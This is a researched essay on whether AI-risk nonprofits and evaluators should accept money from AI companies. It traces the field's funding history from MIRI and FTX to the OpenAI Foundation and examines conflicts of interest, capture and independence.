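# Should AI-risk organisations seek money from technology companies?

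## AI-risk organisations, corporate giving and what independence means

AI-risk organisations work outside the AI companies to research, measure or publicise the danger of serious harm from advanced AI, or to seek rules to prevent it. Many are nonprofits that depend on donations. The firms that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, now hold more money than any other likely donor, if you include the fortunes of their founders and staff. People in the field disagree about whether to ask them for money. A gift could pay for work that nobody else will fund, but it could also make that work worse or lead outsiders to distrust it.

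METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI systems to find out whether the companies building them are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. If one of these companies offered METR a large unrestricted grant, which it could spend on any part of its work, the money would help it hire. METR recruits from the same small pool of researchers as the companies do, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that a shortage of donations holds back recruitment, especially given what AI companies now pay. More researchers would mean more tests and perhaps better ones. But the donor would be helping to pay the people who write the next report on its model, and most readers of that report cannot repeat the tests themselves.

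Refusing money from AI companies solves only part of the problem of independence. METR takes none, but it uses a great many free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models) from the companies it assesses. Its ties to one of them have since grown closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's.

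### Who does this work, and who has to believe it

Some AI-risk organisations do technical research on how models work and how to make them safer, producing papers, code and methods. FAR.AI, for instance, tests how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone tries to break them. This work mostly has to convince other researchers, who can often repeat the experiments. A donor's stake in a result is less worrying when others can check it.

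Evaluators, who test AI models or check companies' safety claims, are in a harder position. They produce judgements, usually in reports, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists policymakers, investors, insurers and the users of AI among those who need to rely on them. These readers seldom see the evidence, because much of it is confidential, so they have to trust the evaluator. The paper estimates that the profession has only a few hundred full-time staff, spread over a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Many of the nonprofits specialise. Apollo Research, for example, looks mainly for deception by models, and SecureBio for biological dangers. Demand will grow, because an Illinois law will require large AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. For now, the companies mostly decide which evaluators get access and on what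 terms. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Policy researchers, such as those at GovAI, write reports, forecasts and proposals for laws. Epoch AI gathers data on the AI industry and supplies many of the figures that others argue over. Officials and legislators read this work but rarely have time to check it, so they rely partly on the author's reputation. Opponents of a proposal will look up who paid for it, and some organisations make that easy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

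Campaigning groups produce public pressure. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems, organises protests and lobbies politicians. Such a group needs voters, legislators and its own volunteers to believe that it means what it says. A gift from an AI company could damage that trust even if it did not change the group's conduct, because the group is asking for rules that the company would have to obey.

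Training programmes turn newcomers into researchers and policy staff. BlueDot Impact runs courses, and MATS places fellows with experienced mentors. These programmes need applicants to trust the teaching and employers to trust the quality of the graduates. Because AI companies are among those employers, they have an ordinary business reason to support the training, and the programmes have a reason to ask whether their work supplies the industry with staff or helps restrain it.

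The same offer of money therefore carries different risks for different recipients. An evaluator that accepts a company grant has much more to lose than a training programme that accepts the same amount on the same terms, because the value of an evaluator's work depends mostly on whether strangers trust it.

### Gifts, contracts and political money

Corporate philanthropy is money, goods or services that a company gives for a public purpose without being owed a product or other deliverable in return. The company may still benefit from goodwill or from useful research that anyone can read.

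A paid contract does create such a debt. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. Even if its motive is public-spirited, Anthropic is buying a service when it pays for an evaluation directly.

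The distinction matters because a contractor who wants the next contract has a reason to please the client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present market for AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating, and securities full of risky mortgages received top ratings. The comparison is a warning from another industry, not evidence about AI evaluators, but the incentive is clear. A grant weakens that incentive only if the recipient does not need the grant renewed, because a nonprofit that expects the same money every year is in much the same position as a contractor.

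Companies use political spending, a separate category, to influence elections or legislation through lobbyists or donations to campaign groups. United States tax law separates some of this spending from charity by barring charities from backing candidates and limiting how much they may lobby. The separation is far from complete, because a company can also give to a research institute whose proposals suit it. Such a gift takes the form of philanthropy, but an outsider may reasonably wonder about its purpose.

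A founder's private gift comes from the founder's own fortune, and the company's management has no say in it. It is one kind of company-derived money, a term that covers donations from founders, staff or foundations whose wealth consists of an AI company's shares. Because that wealth rises and falls with the share price, a critical report could in principle cost the donor money, even if the donor is sincerely worried about AI or dislikes how the company behaves.

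Companies also give in-kind support, such as computing credits, model access or staff time, which can make an organisation more dependent on the company than cash would. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as the funding runs, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. An organisation that loses a grant can, at least in theory, replace it with money from another funder, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased model.

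### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as income, could sway a judgement that should rest on other grounds, even if nobody does anything wrong. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reviews research on this, much of it medical, and describes doctors who believed that payments and small gifts did not affect their decisions, although measurement showed that they did. Much of the effect seems to be unconscious, and people afterwards find respectable reasons for what they were already inclined to do. It is uncertain how far this applies to people who test AI models, but the research does undermine the defence, common in every field, that an honest person has no conflict to declare.

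Machine learning researchers were slow to start declaring conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements. The search matched words, so it could not distinguish a large grant from a word of thanks. Only three papers in the whole collection included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

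Grants and fees are not the only secondary interests that matter. An evaluator may hope for a job at the company, or have a spouse who owns its shares. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, includes a checklist of conflicts in its published standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist covers employment at the company during the evaluation but omits recent jobs and pending offers. He points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the entry for simultaneous employment was "No" although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He draws on METR's own disclosures, which counts in METR's favour, but the case also shows how a form can miss a conflict that everyone involved knows about.

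Capture occurs when a body meant to scrutinise an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. A conflict of interest can exist from the day a grant arrives, but capture usually takes longer and may not require a grant. Kalkar and colleagues fear it for AI evaluation because companies largely control what gets tested, who does the testing and what the public learns. They regard the trend of evaluators working inside the companies as an early symptom. Brundage and colleagues describe one way capture could happen. An evaluator who must stay on good terms with a developer to get access to next year's model has a reason to leave out or soften findings that would embarrass the developer. This argument rests on incentives, and a documented case of an evaluator softening a report to keep its access would be much stronger evidence.

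### Three senses of independence

When a company, a critic and a nonprofit all use the word "independent", they may be talking about different things.

Independence of judgement means that an organisation's own people choose the questions and methods, interpret the results, and publish them without outside pressure. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation similarly, but they also require the means to run and repeat the tests and the institutional support to continue. Their example is a joint exercise in 2025 in which several governments' AI institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. The Kenyan team could contribute its judgement to the exercise without controlling it.

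An organisation is financially independent if it could anger any one of its funders, lose the money and carry on. METR relies on this idea in *Why donate?*, where it credits a wide range of donors with keeping its evaluations trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues report that financial auditing rules often treat a firm's independence as potentially threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. They doubt that those limits would suit AI, where an evaluator may have only a few possible clients.

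Other tests of independence don't set a number. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out ownership or governance by an AI company, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings. The letter would allow a fixed fee. It came out on the same day as the Accenture deal. According to Stanciuc, Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That looks much like other significant business, so Accenture might not meet the letter's conditions.

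Outsiders can regard an organisation as independent if a well-informed stranger would trust its findings. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff are to write down every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person with no tie to METR, on reading it all, would trust the assessment materially less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), raises the same question about METR and its fellow members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities pay for the evaluators, and that staff move among all of them. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. His argument concerns this structure and identifies no false finding, as he more or less concedes when he sets individual actions and intentions aside. It is still a fair argument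 about trust, since a reasonable person could trust an assessment less because of the evaluator's ties, even if no finding had been shown to be false.

METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It has many donors and takes no cash from the companies it assesses. Yet *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre shared with some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. Refusing company money does not address that criticism and, if anything, makes an organisation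 more dependent on the donors its critics distrust.

An organisation can also have some protection for its judgement but hardly any financial independence. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The money sits in a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one early without the trustees' agreement, which protects a member who rules against Meta. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board relies wholly on Meta to keep refilling the trust. An organisation can also have a reputation for independence that it has not earned, as long as a conflict of interest, such as a job offer, stays secret.

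An AI-risk organisation thinking of approaching an AI company for money still has two questions to answer. Would the company fund the work, when some of it is meant to find faults in the company's own products? And should the organisation ask, given how the money might affect its judgement, its finances and outsiders' trust in it?

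## How the field was funded, and how donors' own stakes in AI were handled

Until 2023, most of the money for work on AI risk came from people who had grown rich in technology, and very little came from AI companies. Several of the most generous donors also owned shares in AI companies. People in the field decided how to handle these stakes case by case, often after the donor had already given the money.

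### The Singularity Institute and its donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it first tried to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people, then turned in 2005 to the harm such AI might do. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its lead donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. A charity that warned about advanced AI had thus helped one of the first companies trying to build it raise money, and the charity's main donor now had a stake in that company.

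Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, also went from donor to investor. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he was sceptical about the danger until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. By the end of 2010 he was giving money. Michael Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) announced that Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software firm, would match gifts to the institute up to a total of $125,000. Readers of the forum LessWrong reported their own gifts, which included a cheque for $13,200, the $2,700 in one reader's bank account and $100 from a student. The member who shared the appeal there disclosed that he had spent a few months at the institute as a visiting fellow.

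Tallinn later invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. Nobody seems to have treated holdings like his or Thiel's as a problem for the institute. There was a decent reason for this at the time, since the institute wrote theory and ran conferences. It did not test DeepMind's systems, and nothing it published was likely to affect the value of anyone's shares.

### Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute

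Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. In 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found. The institute acted as an intermediary, a body that chooses who gets a donor's money. It put some distance between Musk and the recipients by holding an open competition and asking outside experts to review the proposals. That summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, most of them at universities.

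An expert panel can prevent a donor from favouring particular applicants, but it can't prevent the donor from acquiring a stake in AI later. Later that year Musk co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit. According to the Chronicle, donors gave OpenAI about $137 million between its founding and its fourth birthday, and Musk supplied around a third of that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Earlier that month he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, and a pause would have held back its established rivals.

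This does not show that the institute wrote the letter for Musk's benefit. Tallinn supported the letter even though he had money in Anthropic, and he told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed. But a sceptic could reasonably ask whose interests the letter served. The institute could not have foreseen in 2015 that Musk, its donor, would compete with the firms it criticised.

### The Partnership on AI

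In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a forum they funded to work out good practice with academics and civil society groups. The companies had a stake in the results, since any good practice would apply to them. They dealt with this by giving outsiders as many board seats as the companies had.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said it had learned from its fellow members, but that civil society had a shrinking role. It had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technology that allows mass surveillance, which a forum with those companies as members was unlikely to support.

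Access Now complained that membership of the Partnership had brought too little influence over what the companies did. It did not accuse the Partnership of suppressing a finding to please a donor. The complaint was one member's judgement, and other nonprofits stayed. But it points to a weakness in equal representation, since the companies could share control of the forum without binding themselves to follow its advice.

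### Open Philanthropy pays OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was building AI. Open Philanthropy gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but it came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee safety and governance work jointly with another board member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from how OpenAI spent the money.

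The argument was roughly that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. A funder with a place inside OpenAI could encourage alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) and introduce OpenAI to people who worked on risk. Open Philanthropy conceded that the size of the grant would surprise readers. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a $3.75 million grant to MIRI later that year, also over three years, which was an eighth of what OpenAI had received.

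Near the end of its account of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its strategy, and that it had consulted its advisers before recommending the grant, but it did not say which ones. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, they were advising on a gift to their own employer. Nothing in the account suggests that they or Karnofsky recused themselves.

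Disclosure at least allowed outsiders to see this and object, as many have done since. But Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that from August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such ties and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, because it judged that some had needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and recipients. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up, and staff still had to declare relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Privacy is a fair concern when a form lists who lives with whom, but after this change outsiders could no longer check whether the internal process had worked.

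It is hard to say what the $30 million achieved. If all of it is in the Chronicle's $137 million, it made up a little over a fifth of OpenAI's early donations. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to start. Without it, this participant thought, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and created its profit-making arm before 2019. Another participant wondered whether OpenAI would have lasted long enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Neither could settle the question, and Karnofsky is not a disinterested source.

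### The same funder and Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Daniela, by then married to Karnofsky, became its president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year but continued to help run Open Philanthropy, which was funding a large share of outside research on AI risk. He has said publicly that he has equity in Anthropic through his wife. Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run MIRI, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Tallinn had argued for Muehlhauser's appointment and told Semafor that he wanted someone on the board to represent his worries.

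Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, having already left Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not announced the appointment, and that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic commits to safeguards as its models become more capable. His conflict of interest was probably more serious in the years before the move, when he had a say in grants to outside organisations while his household owned part of a company some of them might criticise. Critics, however, often cite the move as the moment when funder and company became entangled.

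Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. The policy also discourages staff from joining the boards of organisations that Coefficient funds, which is more or less what Karnofsky did at OpenAI. By these standards, the 2017 grant would need much more separation between the people deciding on it and the people benefiting from it.

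The rules apply to staff, but much of the remaining stake belongs to the donors. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial profile, says Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, they gave up any personal profit from those shares, but their grantmakers would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. More money of this kind may be coming. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new AI fortunes.

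*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a critical and sometimes careless blog post, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced any of Coefficient's grants, but it says that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. This is slightly overstated, because under the current policy a grant investigator who is a close friend of Karnofsky should declare the friendship. However, Coefficient runs the process privately, so outsiders have to take its word that it works.

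### Tallinn lets others choose, up to a point

Tallinn's stake in AI is larger and more direct than that of most donors. He has put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and Anthropic named him as leader of its first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", though he worried that backing Anthropic would add another competitor to the race. By 2023 he had concluded that the plan had failed, because companies that were privately concerned about the danger avoided public steps to address it.

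He has also defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders would have found the money elsewhere and that he can give away more when his investments do well. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour and partly so as not to signal approval of its plans.

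Since 2019 Tallinn has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises applications and asks a changing group of assessors, called recommenders, to judge them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the process. For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the benefit of each additional dollar would fall as the grant grew. The recommenders then argue and revise their figures. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money. Software combines both sets of estimates into a list of grants. In 2025 Tallinn could then make some final adjustments.

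He delegates a lot but keeps some important powers. He draws up the list of possible recommenders, from which the final group is picked partly at random, and decides how much weight each one's judgement carries. An obvious objection is that if the recommenders think as he does, the grants could be roughly the ones he would have made himself.

The objection could mean that the recommenders protect Tallinn's investments, but the grants give little support to that. In the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global. Moskovitz, who had started to give through the same process, added $480,000. The halt PauseAI wants would be very bad for Anthropic's shares. Tallinn's money also went to METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, and in 2025 to AI Lab Watch, which tracked how AI companies behave on safety. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, according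 to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI scores companies on their safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7.

The recommenders may still share his beliefs, and the objection is stronger on this point. Nine of the twelve in 2025 agreed to be named. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which Tallinn has supported since 2010. Another was Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote about OpenAI's assessors and who has long been very worried about AI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also names Mowshowitz as a recommender, along with Scott Alexander, another blogger, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These people disagree about plenty, but most of them come from the same few overlapping communities.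 Campos and Schiff mention the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and they are hardly hostile to the field, since Campos founded SaferAI.

MIRI received $1,607,000, one of the three largest awards on the 2025 list. The recommenders worked in three groups, and the group of six that included Bourgon and Soares contributed only $46,000 of it. Almost all the rest came from the three people on the "Freedom" track, among them Mowshowitz. MIRI also had to raise money from other donors to claim most of the award. The two MIRI leaders were evidently not responsible for most of the award to their own employer. Even so, Tallinn's process gave a large sum to an organisation whose leaders he had asked to help distribute his money, and an outsider might reasonably want more distance between recommenders and recipients.

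Tallinn has made some effort to bring in different views. The recommenders least likely to share his outlook in 2025 were those on the "Fairness" track, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár have argued in print that AI safety should not be defined around threats to human existence. Their track's choices differed sharply from the others'. It recommended nothing for MIRI and $318,000 for the policy researchers at GovAI, to which the main track gave nothing. But it directed only $1.8 million, about a twentieth of the money and slightly less than the fund had expected, while the Freedom track directed nearly $14 million, more than three times the top of its expected range. The published totals don't show how much of that gap came from Tallinn's weighting and how much from the recommenders' enthusiasm for the applicants.

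Delegation therefore protects well against a donor who wants to reward his company's friends or punish its critics, but much less well against shared assumptions, such as which dangers matter most. About $29 million of the fund's $34.33 million in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The main round grew to $63.64 million in 2026, more than twice the top of the fund's estimated range.

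### The collapse of FTX

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI risk. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2017 MIRI grant for Open Philanthropy, ran it. The fund made grants quickly, partly by letting dozens of people award them on its behalf, and had committed about $160 million by September.

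Bankman-Fried also had a stake in AI. In the spring of 2022, FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic as part of a $580 million funding round, in exchange for non-voting shares. Having no votes limited his influence within the company, but he was still both one of its biggest shareholders and one of the biggest funders of research into the dangers of AI. This dual role attracted little attention at the time.

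FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it turned out that billions of dollars of its customers' money were missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people, relying on those grants. Open Philanthropy invited affected organisations to apply to it instead, which helped them but made the field more dependent on one large funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants, though the post's mistakes elsewhere mean this figure is best treated as a rough indication. Some people had begun to plan around a far larger sum, a billion dollars.

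Organisations that had already received money from FTX might have to return it. A bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover money it gave away before it failed, so that creditors get more of what they are owed, and FTX's administrators did so. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to hand over about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The administrators also went to court for records of $6.5 million that FTX entities had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, said before receiving any demand that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would return the money.

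The Anthropic shares turned out to be among FTX's most valuable assets. The administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud, and his stake in an AI company did not cause FTX's collapse. The collapse is better evidence of the danger of spending promised money and of knowing too little about where a donor's wealth comes from. Recipients of shares earned by working at an AI company face no comparable risk of having to return them, even if the shares later lose most of their value. Still, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the organisations that stand to benefit from Anthropic's wealth remain very conscious of what happened with FTX.

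### The first money from the industry

AI companies began to fund outside safety researchers on a noticeable scale in late 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In October it announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop better tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The fund was about the size of Musk's personal donation eight years earlier, although its backers included four of the best-financed companies in the industry.

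Some of the fund's money came from philanthropy. The Forum credited four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Tallinn and Schmidt had both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, so two of the four partners had a financial interest in a company whose models the research might test.

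The companies put an intermediary between themselves and the researchers. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that specialises in running discussions between opposing groups, administered the fund with help from an advisory committee. The committee included independent experts, experienced grantmakers and people from AI companies, so the industry still had some say in the choices. Later calls for proposals covered biological and computer security and the testing of AI agents, all of which companies need to understand for their own purposes. That doesn't make the research less valuable, but the fund was a less likely source of money for a study of whether its sponsors should slow down.

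The Meridian Institute later closed, and in June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum took over management of the fund. The Forum, which the companies had created and paid for, was now running grants meant to support independent research. No evidence has emerged that it chose worse projects or turned down ones that were awkward for the companies. But the fund's separation from the companies had depended on a small nonprofit staying in business, and the companies' own association was the convenient replacement.

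OpenAI's programme involved even less separation, because the company chose the recipients. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants", in partnership with Schmidt, for research on how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI promised quick decisions and welcomed people new to alignment, which probably drew in some researchers whom the field's usual funders would have missed.

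The grants went ahead, and many academic papers now acknowledge the programme's support. The programme came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time. In May 2024, three months after applications closed, both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Researchers who had just won grants could keep working, but the people at OpenAI who had most wanted the results were leaving or moving to other projects.

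## How AI company money reaches AI-risk organisations today

The grant programmes that AI companies started in 2023 were worth about $10 million each. Far more charitable money is now linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, most of it in shares. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic together had about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). If they paid out a tenth each year, new giving would be about $37 billion. Coefficient Giving's projection of $40 billion a year rests on much the same calculation. So far, only a small amount has visibly reached AI-risk organisations.

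The money can reach these organisations by several routes, which differ in who picks the recipients, what the law requires and how much control the company keeps. The table describes the routes under United States law, since both companies are American.

| Route | Who decides | What the law requires | How far the company can steer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct company grant | Company staff, or an intermediary they choose | No minimum, and no public list of recipients | Completely, unless an intermediary makes the choice |
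| Foundation holding company shares (OpenAI Foundation) | The foundation's board and programme heads | A yearly public return that lists grants, but no minimum payout for a public charity | Little on paper, more in practice if the same people run both |
| Company-owned fund (Anthropic Public Benefit Fund) | Anthropic's board, and later four named managers | No minimum, and no public list of recipients | Completely |
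| Founders' pledges | Each founder | Nothing, because the pledges are not binding | Not as a company, but the founders run it |
| Staff giving with a company match | Each employee | No deadline for passing the money on, if it goes through a donor-advised fund | It sets the terms of the match |
| In-kind support | Company staff | Nothing | Completely, and it can withdraw the support |

### Grants from the company's own budget

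A company can give any amount directly to a charity, and it has no general duty to publish the names of the charities it supports. A charity must report its large donors to the tax authorities, but it can usually remove their names from the public copy of its return. Outsiders therefore tend to learn about a direct grant only when the company or the recipient announces it.

OpenAI's control over such grants has varied widely. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute created to fund outside research. The fund is worth more than £27 million, and OpenAI supplies about a fifth of it. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The institute already had proposals that experts had reviewed, and OpenAI wrote that its money would pay for more of them without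 affecting the selection. If so, a researcher could win a grant without OpenAI evaluating the project.

OpenAI chose the recipients itself in a smaller programme that it announced in August 2026. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects, picked from more than 400 responses, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Most concern jobs, taxes and public services, but a few deal with serious harm from AI. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognise an AI system that is improving itself beyond anyone's control, and when companies and governments should step in. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries could share information about AI and biological dangers.

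These grants are modest, averaging about $71,000 in cash per project, and last six months. OpenAI asked applicants to test, challenge and build on the ideas in a policy paper it published in April. The company says it welcomes challenges to its own assumptions, but it chose both the paper that applicants started from and the winners.

Anthropic's largest direct gifts have gone to causes other than AI risk. TNW lists $200 million committed with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. Anthropic has also started a much smaller programme that is closer to AI risk, with $5 million for independent research into how AI affects its users' wellbeing. Several companies still give jointly through the AI Safety Fund, set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research among the recipients.

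### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26 per cent of the profit-making company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the foundation can also appoint the company's board, which gives it formal control of the company. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the same small group was responsible for both OpenAI's business and the largest pot of money that might pay outsiders to scrutinise it.

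In its latest tax filing, the foundation reported assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes it the country's largest charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the filing. About $140.2 billion of the total is equity in the company and $26.8 billion is rights to further shares. Hardly any was cash, and the foundation had started the year with only about $14 million on hand.

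The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.02 per cent of the $167 billion in assets it held at the end of the year. A private foundation, a type of charity usually funded by one donor or family, must generally pay out about 5 per cent of its investments each year. On $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion, some 200 times what the foundation gave.

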